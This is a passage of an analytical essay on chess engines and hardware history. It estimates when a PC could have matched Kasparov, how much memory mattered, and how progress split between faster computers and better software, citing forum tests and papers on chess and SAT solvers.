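| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1.1 million | 4 MB | 280,000 | 15 points |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 23 million | 64 MB | 360,000 | 20 points |

So for an old PC, "a few Elo" is only slightly too optimistic. Joost Buijs, who began writing chess programs in the 1970s, similarly recalled in Matovic's discussion that the processors of the 1990s were too slow to need a very big table.

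These losses are for Stockfish 15.1 on a fast machine, and the same loss of efficiency lowers the rating more on a slow machine. In another of the wiki's tests, 20% more thinking time gained Stockfish 15.1 about 28 points, so a loss of 10 to 20 points is like losing a tenth to a fifth of a doubling in speed. At the node counts of a 486 or a 75 MHz Pentium, halving the speed lowers Stockfish 8's rating on hippke's ladder by no more than about 110 points, and Houdini 3's by up to 136. A fifth of either drop is under 30 points, well within the ladder's margin of error of about 100.

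### Other evidence on small tables

H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, measured how long a search takes to reach a given depth instead of playing games, and reported the result in reply to Blass in *size of hash almost change nothing for berserk13*. The search slowed down only when the hash table had room for less than a tenth of the positions searched. Below that point, with the best method he tried for choosing which positions to overwrite, speed fell in proportion to the twelfth root of the table's size. At that rate, halving the table slows the search by about 6%, and the table must be 4,096 times smaller before the speed halves.

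If each stored position takes 16 bytes, a 75 MHz Pentium that searches 1.1 million nodes a move needs only 1.8 MB to stay above Muller's limit, and a 486 needs about 0.6 MB. Stockfish seems more sensitive to memory size than Muller's rule implies. The short games on the wiki would need about 2.6 MB by that rule, yet Stockfish lost about 20 points with 4 MB.

Blass tested the effect of memory size by having the program Berserk 13 play itself at a million nodes a move, close to what the 75 MHz Pentium searches in three minutes. The side with a 2 MB hash table beat the side with 256 MB by 37 points to 35. At 2 million nodes a move, the side with the larger table won 39 to 33. Muller objected that matches are a poor way to measure such effects, because detecting a 1% change in speed would take some 80,000 games. Blass's 72 games at each setting are enough to rule out a very large loss of strength,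 but not to measure a loss of 10 or 20 rating points.

The size of the table matters a great deal in another chess task, counting every possible sequence of moves to a fixed depth, which programmers do to check their software. In *Influence of the hashtable's size on perft's speed*, JuLieN reports that a count of about 85 billion sequences took 421 seconds with a 1,024 MB table, 1,909 seconds with 4 MB and 3,037 seconds with none. The count was four and a half times slower with 4 MB than with 1,024 MB, and at the upper end each doubling of the table still brought a gain of about 25%. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so a program that has to count every sequence can store the total for that position and reuse it each time. A program that is playing a game prunes most of those sequences, so it has less repeated work to avoid. No fixed weight for memory, such as the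 ones in Knight's and Moravec's formulas, can suit both tasks.

### What has to fit

A chess engine can run with a smaller hash table, but the program itself has to fit in memory. Before a change in August 2014, Stockfish reserved its default 32 MB table as soon as it started. On a PC without enough memory, it crashed before the user could request a smaller one, according to the developer's note on NCM. Someone who tested that version on a 486 with little memory might have blamed inadequate hardware for a fault in one line of the software.

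hammerklavier ran Stockfish 6 on a 386 with 16 MB of memory, of which 4 MB went to the hash table. That is more than the typical 4 to 8 MB, which also had to hold Windows. A well-equipped 486 could thus run Stockfish, but for an ordinary one this remains unproven. A programmer who set out to write for such a PC could probably have used less, since Rebel 6 accepts a hash table as small as 2 MB, according to hippke.

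A neural network increases the amount of memory a chess program needs. Stockfish 8 has no network, but the one Stockfish gained in 2020 came in a file of about 20 MB. In hammerklavier's thread, one member doubted that it would fit on a 486's hard disk. Vinvin replied that disks of 120 to 170 MB were common and that main memory was the obstacle. Zenmastur, who had bought memory for a company's workstations in the early 1990s, thought an above-average machine could have had enough, since buyers who could afford it could get 64 MB. Another member suggested shrinking the network to suit the hardware. That may well have worked, but the result would have been a different program, and nobody has measured its strength.

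Endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with up to a certain number of pieces, are even larger, but a program can do without them. *The Effect of Endgame Tablebases on Modern Chess Engines* (Peterson, 2018) gives sizes of 939 MB for five pieces and 150 GB for six in the compact Syzygy format, and 140 TB for seven in another format. Even the five-piece set would not have fitted on Vinvin's disks.

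hippke thought the seven-piece tables were worth about 50 Elo. The gain from six pieces is much smaller. In very fast games, with the tables already loaded into memory, *Useful data* puts it at 16 points for Stockfish 8 and 3 for Stockfish 15. A later version of *Useful data* adds a test of Stockfish 17.1 over 50,000 games, which found no gain at all. Tables small enough for an old PC would have helped even less. With a development version of Stockfish 10, the four-piece tables gained nothing and the five-piece tables 9 points. The lack of endgame tables therefore hardly affects the chess estimates, and hippke's 2021 benchmarks did not use any.

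### When memory decides: zib03

An estimate based on speed alone can be far wrong, as an example from linear programming shows. In January 2008, researchers published a problem called zib03, with 29 million variables and nearly 20 million constraints. According to Koch and colleagues, the classic simplex algorithm was unsuitable, and the alternative, a barrier method, needed at least about 256 GB of memory. Few people had access to a machine with that much memory, and no solver at the time could solve the problem.

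Part of the reason is how computers address memory. Each byte has a number, and a 32-bit processor works with numbers 32 binary digits long. That allows

2^32 = 4,294,967,296

different addresses, or 4 GB. A 32-bit program can't refer directly to anything beyond that, however much memory its owner installs. zib03 needed 64 times as much. Koch and colleagues date the first 64-bit PC processor to 2003 and note that it took quite a few more years for memories above 4 GB to become standard.

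The 486 was also a 32-bit processor, but its 4 GB memory limit hardly mattered because even a well-equipped PC of the time usually had only tens of megabytes. Software often limited usable memory further. Richard Delorme, another participant in Matovic's discussion, recalled that until 1995 many PC programs were written for 16 bits and could use only 640 KB.

Christian Bliek was the first to solve zib03, in April 2009. He ran the solver CPLEX with most of the data on disk, loading parts into memory as needed. The data no longer had to fit in memory, but the work was extremely slow. Each step took 56 hours and the whole run took 139 days, which implies about 60 steps. Later, a machine with 88 cores and 2 TB of memory solved the problem in 16.5 hours, using only about a tenth of that memory.

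The second run was 200 times as fast and had eleven times as many cores as Bliek's run had threads. Even if it used all of them perfectly, faster cores, better software and the absence of disk traffic must together account for the remaining factor of 18, and nobody has separated their effects. Throttling the 2 TB machine to the speed of a 2001 PC would have hidden the memory limit completely, because the machine would still have solved zib03 eventually, whereas a real 2001 PC could have addressed at most a sixty-fourth of the memory required.

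How much a program slows down when it works from disk depends on how it reads its data. An optimisation solver can read long stretches in order, so its speed depends mostly on the disk's bandwidth. A chess program that kept its neural network on disk would have to jump around in the file. A hard disk of the 1990s took roughly 10 milliseconds to reach a new place, over 60,000 times as long as the 486's memory. Even with one jump per position, the program could examine at most about 100 positions a second.

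hippke had written in 2020 that the 4 GB limit made it impossible to run larger neural networks on old processors. A reader replied that it made them "slower, not impossible", because a computer can load one layer of the network at a time, use it and then load the next. This is right in principle, but for a task with a time limit, such as a chess game, a program that is thousands of times too slow is no more useful than one that won't start.

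### When speed alone is enough

An estimate of hardware lag needs two dates, one for speed and one for memory:

earliest possible year = the later of (the year when the speed sufficed, the year when the memory sufficed)

An estimate based on speed alone is safe if ordinary PCs clearly had enough memory before they were fast enough. One can check this by adding up the memory needed for the operating system, the program and its essential data, and comparing the total with the memory of an ordinary PC from the year in question. The next step is to shrink any optional table to fit the remaining memory and test the program at the old PC's node count. If the speed comes from a MIPS rating rather than a real machine, the estimate needs a further allowance of a factor of two. If the essential data doesn't fit, the estimated date has to move to when PCs had enough memory, unless the program is still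 fast enough when it works from disk.

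## In which year was a given amount of computing available?

A computer can count as available in the year its processor is announced, the year it goes on sale, the year its price falls below some threshold, or the year many people own one. For PCs of the 1990s, the first three dates were usually within a few months of each other, but wide ownership could take years longer. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke chose good processors of each year "without going overboard", which meant processors under $1,000.

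### Three processors and their dates

The dates of three processors that matter for the chess experiments show how much the definition changes the answer:

| Processor | Announced | On sale | Price below $1,000 | hippke's year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 486DX4, 100 MHz | 7 March 1994 | March 1994 | At launch ($649) | 1994 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 10 October 1994 | By November 1994 | At launch ($495 to $535) | 1995 |
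| Pentium II, 300 MHz | 7 May 1997 | Third quarter of 1997 | 28 July 1997 ($851) | 1997 |

The announcement dates are from Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide*. The prices are per chip in orders of 1,000. Gwennap (1994), in *Intel Extends 486, Pentium Families*, reported that the DX4 was available immediately. Slater (1994), in *New Pentiums for Notebooks, 486 Upgrades*, reported that the 75 MHz Pentium was in production and that desktop PCs using it were starting to appear. The first notebook to use it, from Toshiba, had a list price of $7,500.

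The Pentium II is the hardest of the three to date. Intel announced the 300 MHz version at $1,981 in May 1997, during Deep Blue's match against Kasparov. But according to Intel (1997), it would reach workstations only in the third quarter, so nobody could have bought a PC with this processor in time for the match. The price had fallen to $851 by 28 July, according to MicroDesign Resources' *Chart Watch* (1997), so the chip met hippke's price limit at about the time that buyers could get it.

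This delay hardly matters for chess, though. On the day of the announcement, more than a dozen manufacturers were selling desktop PCs with the 266 MHz version, a $775 chip that was only 7% slower on SPECint95. Dating a speed by one model can therefore be misleading when a nearly identical one was cheaper and easier to get.

Intel's list can give the wrong date for older machines. It puts all four speeds of the 386DX, from 16 to 33 MHz, under October 1985, when the family first appeared, but hippke dates the 33 MHz version to 1989. Using Intel's date would put the slowest PC in hippke's table more than three years too early.

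A limit of $1,000 for the processor is also much looser than a limit of $1,000 for the whole PC. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that adequate home computers had fallen below $1,000 only that year, with Compaq offering models at $799 and $999.

### Best, typical or most common

Intel announced a 100 MHz Pentium on the same day as the DX4. Gwennap's article gives SPECint92 scores of 51 for the DX4-100 and 100 for the Pentium. An older 66 MHz 486 in a Compaq PC scored 32. A "PC of March 1994" could be any of these three machines, and the fastest was about three times as fast as the slowest. hippke's price limit doesn't determine which to use, since even the fastest chip cost $995. But Intel could make that chip only in small numbers until late that year, and expected most of the first ones to go into servers.

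These scores came from systems with fast caches and memory. Gwennap expected typical PCs to be 10% to 20% slower.

hippke wondered whether a 1997 PC should mean one with two Pentium Pros or a single ordinary Pentium. One processor is the better choice for a home computer of the 1990s, because neither DOS nor the home versions of Windows could use a second. Owners would have needed Unix or Windows NT to use two. In 1994 Intel said that a second Pentium sharing the first one's cache improved performance by 30% to 70%, depending on the program.

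Dating computers by when people owned them gives later years. According to Slater, the 386 had been the best-selling PC processor until its sales began to fall steeply in 1993, four years after hippke's date for the 33 MHz model. The Software Publishers Association's *Personal Computers in 33% of US Households* reports that 57% of the IBM-compatible PCs bought by surveyed American households in 1994 had some kind of 486. Slater (1995) described the Pentium's share of the 1994 PC market as a "significant minority".

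Even these figures describe sales, and people keep their computers for years. In October 1997, a U.S. Census Bureau survey found that 37% of households had a computer. About half of those households, 19.0 million of 37.4 million, had bought their newest machine before 1996. So a typical home PC was about two years old in the year of Deep Blue's win.

The answer also depends on the country. The South China Morning Post's *Pentium leads Intel's march on PC market* reports an estimate that eight out of ten PCs sold in China in the first nine months of 1995 were 486s. In Hong Kong, seven out of ten were 486s and 20% were Pentiums.

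The best definition depends on the question. The date when a good PC went on sale is enough to determine whether somebody with a better program could have beaten Kasparov on a PC. Estimating how many copies of a program the world's computers could have run requires knowing how many people owned such machines. Both ends of a hardware lag should use the same definition, because comparing a new PC at the start with an old one at the end overstates the lag.

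### Converting a factor into years

Errors in computing power are factors, while a lag is a number of years. Suppose computers get faster by a constant proportion g each year, so that g = 0.26 means 26%. After t years, their speed is

speed = starting speed × (1 + g)^t

If a program turns out to need f times as much speed as first thought, its date moves later by the time it takes computers to become f times as fast. Setting (1 + g)^t = f and taking logarithms gives

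shift in years = ln f / ln(1 + g)

For example, if f is 3 and speed doubles every 18 months (59% growth a year), the shift is 1.10 / 0.46 = 2.4 years. SPECint performance has grown more slowly, at about 26% a year in the 1990s and 10.5% since 2017, according to Shape of Code.

| Error in speed | Speed doubles every 18 months | 26.2% a year | 10.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 4.1 years |
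| 2 times | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 6.9 years |
| 3 times | 2.4 years | 4.7 years | 11.0 years |
| 10 times | 5.0 years | 9.9 years | 23.1 years |

At 26% a year, the threefold range among the PCs of March 1994 is worth almost five years.

An error that is small in orders of magnitude can therefore be large in years. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke estimated the error in the computing estimates at less than 50% and called it small compared with a gap of two to three orders of magnitude. A 50% error is 0.18 orders of magnitude, less than a tenth of the gap, but at 26% annual growth it shifts the date by 1.7 years, about a sixth of a ten-year lag. hippke allowed up to two more years for uncertainty about when the processors came out.

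The same article equates the gap of two to three orders of magnitude with slightly more than ten years. At one doubling every 18 months, an increase of two orders of magnitude takes 10 years and an increase of three takes 15. At the SPECint growth rate of the 1990s, the same increases take 20 and 30 years. The gap in years therefore depends as much on the growth rate as on the chess measurements.

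hippke was more cautious in 2021, warning that the match between node rates and years could be off by "a factor of a few", except around 2000 and at the present day. The four PCs in hippke's table show why no single growth rate will do:

| Period | Growth in Stockfish's node rate | Shift from a threefold error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 to 1995 | 36% a year | 3.6 years |
| 1995 to 1999 | 113% a year | 1.5 years |
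| 1999 to 2021, all 16 cores at the end | 33% a year | 3.8 years |
| 1999 to 2021, one core at the end | 18% a year | 6.8 years |

Growth from 1995 to 1999 is very fast partly because the table's 1995 Pentium was one of the slower models on sale, while its 1999 Pentium III was nearer the top of the range.

### When could a PC have matched Kasparov?

hippke's 2021 post says that Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on the hardware of 1997. The numbers published in the same post point to an earlier date.

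On hippke's ladder of ratings, the program needs about 83,000 nodes a move to reach 2850. The games behind its starting rating allowed 22.5 seconds a move, so the PC must examine

83,000 / 22.5 = 3,700 nodes per second

That is between the speeds of the 386 that hippke dates to 1989, which ran at 1,000, and the Pentium dated to 1995, which ran at 6,200. If speed grew by a constant percentage between them, the date is

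1989 + 6 × ln(3.7 / 1) / ln(6.2 / 1) = 1993.3

This is a recalculation from hippke's figures, not a result that hippke published.

The 60 MHz Pentium supports this estimate. If the number of positions examined per second is proportional to clock rate, it would have examined about 5,000 a second. Intel introduced the processor in March 1993 and was charging less than $900 for it a year later.

The evidence conflicts on whether the 486DX4-100, hippke's answer in 2020, was fast enough. Slater reported that the 75 MHz Pentium was a third faster than the DX4-100 on SPECint92, which would put the DX4-100 at about 4,600 nodes a second, enough to pass. But hammerklavier's readings from similar 486s were no higher than 2,000, which would make the DX4-100 too slow at 22.5 seconds a move. The date of 1993 doesn't depend on which figure is right, because the 60 MHz Pentium came out a year before the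 DX4-100.

One forum estimate suggests a later date. In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, Vinvin put Stockfish 11 at 2900 to 2950 on a 75 MHz Pentium, without giving a thinking time. hippke considered Stockfish 11 about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 on modern hardware. If the gap was the same on a slow PC, Stockfish 8 would have been rated 2750 to 2800, a little below Kasparov. To match him, it would have needed a Pentium of roughly 105 to 140 MHz, and Intel's 133 MHz model came out in June 1995.

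### Where 1997 may have come from

A confusion of units most likely explains hippke's later date. The ladder lists thousands of nodes per *move*, while the speeds of the old PCs are in thousands of nodes per *second*. The post describes matching one to the other but shows no division by the thinking time. Reading 83,000 nodes per move as 83,000 nodes per second would be the same as assuming the program had one second per move.

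To test this, one can reconstruct hippke's scale of years. The post matches 200,000 nodes a second to the year 2000. In reply to a reader, hippke said that the other end had been set by hand, with 100 million nodes a second in 2022. A line between those points has growth of 32.6% a year. Extended back to 83,000, it gives

2000 − ln(200 / 83) / ln(1.326) = 1996.9

which is hippke's date. Using the four PCs instead of the line gives 1998.

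The reader's exchange with hippke also fits this explanation. The reader expected the top of the Stockfish 8 curve to meet the newest programs on the chart, then noticed that this version was from 2016 and found the curve only "slightly off". hippke agreed and suggested that the scale could be adjusted by one year. The highest point on the ladder is 17.5 million nodes a move, which falls at 2016 on the reconstructed scale if it is misread as nodes per second. The correct conversion is 777,000 nodes a second, which falls at 2005. With that conversion, the curve would have ended 11 years before the program's release, too large a gap to look only slightly off.

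The 1997 date would be right only if players took three seconds a move, which is faster than championship chess is played. According to the four-PC table, a PC of 1997 would have run Stockfish at about 28,000 nodes a second, so it would have needed three seconds to examine 83,000 nodes.

Correcting only the units would still give the wrong year, because the straight line overstates the speed of older PCs. It implies 49,000 nodes a second in 1995 and 9,000 in 1989, which are eight or nine times the speeds in hippke's own table, a larger error than "a factor of a few". With the correct 3,700 nodes a second, the line would give 1986. The units mistake makes the year too late and the line makes it too early, which may be why 1997 did not look obviously wrong.

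### Ten years or fifteen?

hippke's 2021 post reduced the estimated hardware lag. It describes the gap as about ten years at most, from 1997 to roughly 2006, when ordinary PC programs of the day reached Kasparov's level. It recalls the gap in the earlier version as "more like" 15 years, and prefers the new figure because it uses measured node rates instead of MIPS.

The recollection of 15 years does not match the 2020 article, which gives slightly more than ten, or the opening of the 2021 post, which describes the earlier result as about ten. The dates in the 2020 article, 1994 for the 486 and about 2006 for PC programs, are 12 years apart. The figure of 15 may come from converting the upper end of the range of two to three orders of magnitude to years, at one doubling every 18 months.

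If the 1997 date does come from mixed-up units, measuring nodes directly moves the starting date from 1994 to 1993 and lengthens the lag slightly, to 13 years. Speed readings from real 486s vary too much to support such close agreement with the MIPS method, but this result still removes the reason for cutting the estimate to ten years.

A different point on the curve gives a similar lag. hippke reports that in the 2020 experiment, Stockfish 8 was still rated about 3000 when slowed to the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a 1997 PC. At the Swedish list's average gain of 54 points a year, the list's best program would have reached 3000 in 2009, 12 years later. The same linear trend reaches 2850 in 2006, so it is a reasonable guide to this part of the list.

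### Three minutes a move

At the pace of Kasparov's match, which allowed 180 seconds a move instead of 22.5, a PC needs only 460 nodes a second. Even the original 16 MHz 386 of 1985 would have reached about 485 if speed fell in proportion to the clock rate. At the 36% annual growth of the early 1990s, this eightfold difference equals almost seven years of progress, which is more than the difference made by most disagreements over which PC to choose.

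The lag should be measured at three minutes a move, because the programs on the Swedish list also play at that pace. In hippke's comparison, the modern program gets 22.5 seconds a move at the start of the lag and the older programs get three minutes at the end, which understates the lag.

The number of nodes Stockfish needs is also uncertain. The next table uses the four PCs to convert several estimates of it into dates. The estimates allow for the ladder's sampling error, CCRL ratings that are too high, and losses as steep as Houdini 3's.

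| Assumption | Nodes needed per move | Date at 22.5 seconds a move | Date at 3 minutes a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder, low end of its sampling error | 45,000 | 1991 | Before 1989 |
| Ladder as published | 83,000 | 1993 | Before 1989 |
| Ladder, high end of its sampling error | 123,000 | 1995 | Before 1989 |
| CCRL ratings 200 points too high | 336,000 | 1996 | 1991 |
| Houdini's losses | 500,000 | 1997 | 1992 |
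| Houdini's losses and CCRL 200 points too high | 1.8 million | 1998 | 1996 |

The last row uses a deliberately pessimistic requirement, 22 times hippke's. At three minutes a move, the date is still a year before Deep Blue's win.

These dates are based on speed alone. A well-equipped PC of 1989 might have been fast enough to match Kasparov, but an ordinary one would probably not have had enough memory for the unmodified program.

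### A range for the lag

The date at the other end is more certain. hippke puts it in 2005 and AI Impacts in 2006. Both rely on the Swedish list, whose computers were several years out of date by then. Shape of Code's growth rates imply that a new PC in 2005 was about twice as fast. Chess programmers usually assume that doubling the speed adds 70 points, which is a little over a year of progress at 54 points a year. A program on a new PC would therefore have reached Kasparov's level in 2004 or 2005.

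This gives a range of 2004 to 2006 for the end of the lag. For the start, at three minutes a move, the range is 1989 to 1996. The extremes are

shortest lag: 2004 − 1996 = 8 years

longest lag: 2006 − 1989 = 17 years

Both extremes require every error to fall the same way. If the errors at the two ends are independent, their squares add. The start is then 1992.5, give or take 3.5 years, and the end is 2005, give or take one. The combined margin is

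√(3.5² + 1²) = 3.6 years

So the lag is about 12 or 13 years, with a likely range of 9 to 16. The range is a judgement about plausible errors, not a statistical confidence interval. hippke's figures of 10 and 15 years both lie inside it.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the start of the lag, so a better date for when PC programs overtook Kasparov would barely reduce it. The most useful experiment would pit Stockfish 8 against rated programs at three minutes a move, with its nodes and hash table limited to what a 486 or an early Pentium could handle. That would replace the ladder's long chain of self-play matches.

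An error in the rating scales would change the lag less if it affected both the start and end dates. Suppose the CCRL and Swedish lists both rate computers 100 points too high compared with people. Stockfish would then need 123,000 nodes a move instead of 83,000, which moves the start about 1.3 years later at the growth rate of the early 1990s. The Swedish programs would need another 100 points, which moves the end 1.9 years later at their usual pace. Because both dates move later, the lag between them would change by only about half a year.

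## How much of the progress came from hardware and how much from software?

Faster computers did more than better programs to bring PCs up to the playing strength of the mid-1990s. Software matters more for reaching today's strength, because programs from the 1990s can't play at that level on any affordable computer. The split therefore depends on the level of play, and also on whether a researcher changes the program or the computer first.

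### Four combinations

An experiment on this question needs an old program, a new program, an old computer and a new computer. They make four combinations:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | Strength at the start | Strength after changing only the hardware |
| **New program** | Strength after changing only the software | Strength at the end |

A researcher can go from an old program on an old computer to a new program on a new computer by changing either the computer or the program first. The total gain is the same in either order, but the amount attributed to hardware can differ. A new program may gain more from a fast computer than an old program does, for instance because it can use several cores.

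The new program on the old computer can also compete directly against the old program on the new computer. If it wins, software contributed more than hardware over the period.

### Christiano's three factors

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing version of this experiment in chess. He wanted to know how quickly software improves when people put much more research into it, and he divided progress into three factors:

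1. Better software.
2. Bigger computers.
3. Software that is better adapted to bigger computers.

A program that searches on 16 cores may be much stronger than its predecessor on a modern PC but no stronger on a 486. Programmers produced that gain, but it requires the bigger computer. A forecaster estimating what a burst of research could achieve on existing machines should leave it out.

Christiano proposed two matches to isolate this third factor. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its time, and the tester cuts the new program's computing power until it can only just win. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the tester raises the old program's computing power until it catches up. In his hypothetical example, the new program needs only 1% of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Software would then have improved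 100-fold at the old level of play and 10,000-fold at the new one, and the 100-fold difference between the two would come from adaptation.

The results differ partly because programmers write for the computers they have. A modern program loses some of its advantage on a slow machine, and an old program makes poor use of a fast one.

Diminishing returns would also produce some of the difference between Christiano's two matches, even if nobody had adapted anything. By Laskos's rule of thumb for the program Houdini, gaining 200 Elo points takes about 5 times as much computing at a million nodes a move and about 44 times as much at a billion. So if a new program were 200 points stronger than an old one at every speed, software progress would look like a factor of 5 on the slow computer and 44 on the fast one.

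Christiano also warned that the match on old hardware understates progress if programmers have stopped working on chess for such slow machines, and they largely have. In a discussion under *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke said developers test Stockfish mostly in very fast games, which still allow it a few million nodes a move, and competitions allow more. hippke thought nobody optimises for lower node counts. A 75 MHz Pentium examines only about 1.1 million nodes in three minutes, so a modern program written for such a PC would probably beat Stockfish on it.

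For the full prize, Christiano wanted the tester to match the old computer's memory and leave out endgame tables. He also wanted to exclude knowledge that programmers had gained by using large computers, such as lessons from millions of automated games, because counting it would credit people with work that hardware had done. He said he would probably pay hippke $1,000 for the 2020 experiment. A larger prize would require published data and a test of an old program on new hardware, which the experiment lacked.

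### Rebel loses every game

hippke's first choice for the missing half was Fritz, a leading PC program of the 1990s. However, versions of Fritz from before 2001 can't communicate with modern testing software. hippke used Rebel 6 instead, because its author, Ed Schröder, had converted it to the modern standard. In an overnight run on a modern PC, Rebel lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish.

Such a result gives only a minimum for the rating difference, because a score of zero corresponds to an infinite difference. If Rebel drew three games in 1,000 on average, it would have about a 5% chance of drawing none. Three draws in 1,000 games is a score of 0.15%, which corresponds to a difference of about 1,130 Elo points. The true difference is probably larger, if the Elo formula holds for such unequal players.

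This conflicts with hippke's separate estimate of 2689 for Rebel on modern hardware, but that estimate was probably too high. hippke rated Stockfish 13 at 3544, so at 2689 Rebel should have scored about 7 points in 1,000 games against it. Rebel also had to play through an adaptor that slowed it down, although hippke allowed it an extra second to compensate.

A more precise measurement required playing enough games to include some draws, which hippke expected to take about 15 days on an ordinary PC. Because hippke was on holiday without a good computer, the next comparison used a more recent pair of programs instead.

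### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Stockfish 3 came out in 2013 and Stockfish 13 in 2021. To measure the hardware progress, hippke compared a good PC processor from each year. The older one ran Stockfish at 10 million nodes a second and the newer one at 78 million, about 8 times as fast.

Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing (range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13. On equal hardware, Stockfish 13 led by 379 Elo points on the CCRL list and 631 in the Stockfish team's self-play tests. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing made up 189 points, which is 50% of the CCRL gap and 30% of the self-play gap. hippke concluded that computing explains 30% to 50% of progress in chess and software explains 50% to 70%.

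That conclusion gives hardware too much credit. The gaps of 379 and 631 points come from programs on equal hardware, so they consist entirely of software gains. Total progress is the software gap plus the hardware gain, which makes hardware's share

189 / (189 + 379) = 33%

or, with the larger gap,

189 / (189 + 631) = 23%

One can also count doublings instead of rating points. The 8-fold gain from hardware is three doublings and the 32-fold gain from software is five, so hardware accounts for three of the eight doublings, or 38%.

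These shares differ because the measurements are slightly inconsistent. With eight times the computing, Stockfish 3 gained about 63 points per doubling. At that rate, the five doublings it needed to catch up are worth 315 points, which is less than either published gap, and diminishing returns should lower the total further. The gap in hippke's own games was probably nearer 300 points. That would put hardware's share at a little under 40%, in line with the share calculated by counting doublings.

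hippke played only fast games, with 30 seconds or less for the whole game, and assumed that slower ones would give similar results. The comparison also includes some of Christiano's third factor. Stockfish 13 has a neural network, which suits modern processors, and the hardware gain depends on programs that can use many cores.

Before running this test, hippke guessed that software was responsible for about 70% of progress, based on 700 points from eight years of Stockfish development and 375 from hardware. But hippke also estimated that computing had grown 400 times, which is worth about 600 points, not 375, by the usual rule of 70 points per doubling. The measured growth of 8 times is worth only 210. The guess therefore had little support, though it was close to software's corrected share of 62% to 77%.

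### Fritz and the 1995 championship

hippke later compared Fritz, whose 1995 version had won the world computer championship, with Stockfish 8. Christiano preferred Stockfish 8 to later versions because it has no neural network, so it owes less to large computers used during its development.

Christiano concluded from hippke's graphs that modern software could have let a team win the 1995 championship while spending about 50 times less on computing than the winner, and that modern hardware could have cut the spending by a factor of far more than 1,000. So hardware had improved more when measured at the 1995 level of play. He thought software was far more important at the 2015 level, because no practical amount of computing would bring the old program up to it.

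When Christiano wrote this, neither of them had published a summary of the experiment, so the factor of 50 is his reading of a graph. Figures for Rebel 6 allow a rough check. The Swedish list rated Rebel at 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Scaling up from the 75 MHz model, that PC would run Stockfish at about 7,440 nodes a second, or

7,440 × 180 = 1.34 million nodes

in three minutes. On hippke's ladder, Stockfish 8 reaches 2415 with about 16,000 nodes, which takes an 85th of the time. If it lost strength as fast as Houdini at low speeds, it would need about 61,000 nodes, or a 22nd of the time. Christiano's factor of 50 lies between these, though the check mixes two rating lists.

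The hardware factor is also plausible. In hippke's table of processors under $1,000, the 2021 model, using all 16 cores, runs Stockfish about 11,500 times as fast as the 1995 model.

Christiano called software "several times less important" than hardware by this measure. The difference is smaller when counted in doublings. The software factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, and the hardware factors of 1,000 and 11,500 are 10 and 13.5 doublings, so hardware contributed roughly two to two and a half times as much as software.

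### A telephone against a desktop

In *Komodo 8*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2014) tested new software against fast hardware, after hearing two strong players argue that all recent progress in chess programs came from faster computers. He ran Komodo 8, then among the strongest programs, on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top program from 2006, on a four-core desktop. He also timed how long Komodo took on each device to search 20 plies from the starting position, and found the desktop about 50 times as fast.

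Komodo won four games and drew two. A score of 5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 280 points, but six games are too few for a reliable figure. Even if the programs had been equally strong, one of them would have had a 1-in-8 chance of winning all four decisive games. The match was so short because Silver had to enter every move on the phone by hand.

A reader objected that general benchmarks put desktops only 8 to 10 times ahead of phones. Another timed a chess program on both and got a factor of 41, which supports Silver. A more serious problem is that Silver measured the speed ratio with Komodo, while Shredder, written for the processors of 2006, may have gained less from the 2014 desktop. Silver also wrote for ChessBase, which was selling Komodo 8. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that programs had not improved at all.

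### Why a regression gives hardware almost all the credit

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) reached a very different result in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, without running any old programs. They collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a line to the data. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. They attributed the other 12% to other factors, including better algorithms.

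The two trends in their data show where the 88% comes from. Computing power grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, and

0.14 × 242 = 34 points a year

while ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. But software improved throughout those decades too, and the newest programs usually ran on the fastest machines. A regression of ratings on computing power alone credits hardware with any software gain that arrived at the same time. Thompson and colleagues also counted the positions that programs examined, so code that examined positions faster on the same machine would count as more computing power. Their 88% shows how closely strength and computing rose together, not how much strength would have risen with the programs unchanged.

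In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) estimated software's contribution by subtracting hardware's estimated contribution from the total progress. For chess, the estimates were very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress. Across the six fields, which included Go, factoring large numbers and physics simulation, software gains were 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. Grace cautioned that some of the estimates may overstate software's contribution, because people tend to report on problems where software has improved quickly.

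### Logic solvers on a real 1999 PC

One team ran old and new satisfiability (SAT) solvers on both old and new computers. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false and looks for values that make the whole formula true. Engineers use these solvers to find faults in circuit designs, among other things.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested new solvers on a Pentium III from 1999, which ran at 467 MHz and had 1.5 GB of memory. They ran old solvers on a computer with an Intel Xeon processor that they had bought in 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many it solved:

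| Solver | Year | On the 1999 PC | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| **Three old solvers combined** | | **87** | **124** |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| **Three new solvers combined** | | **124** | **198** |

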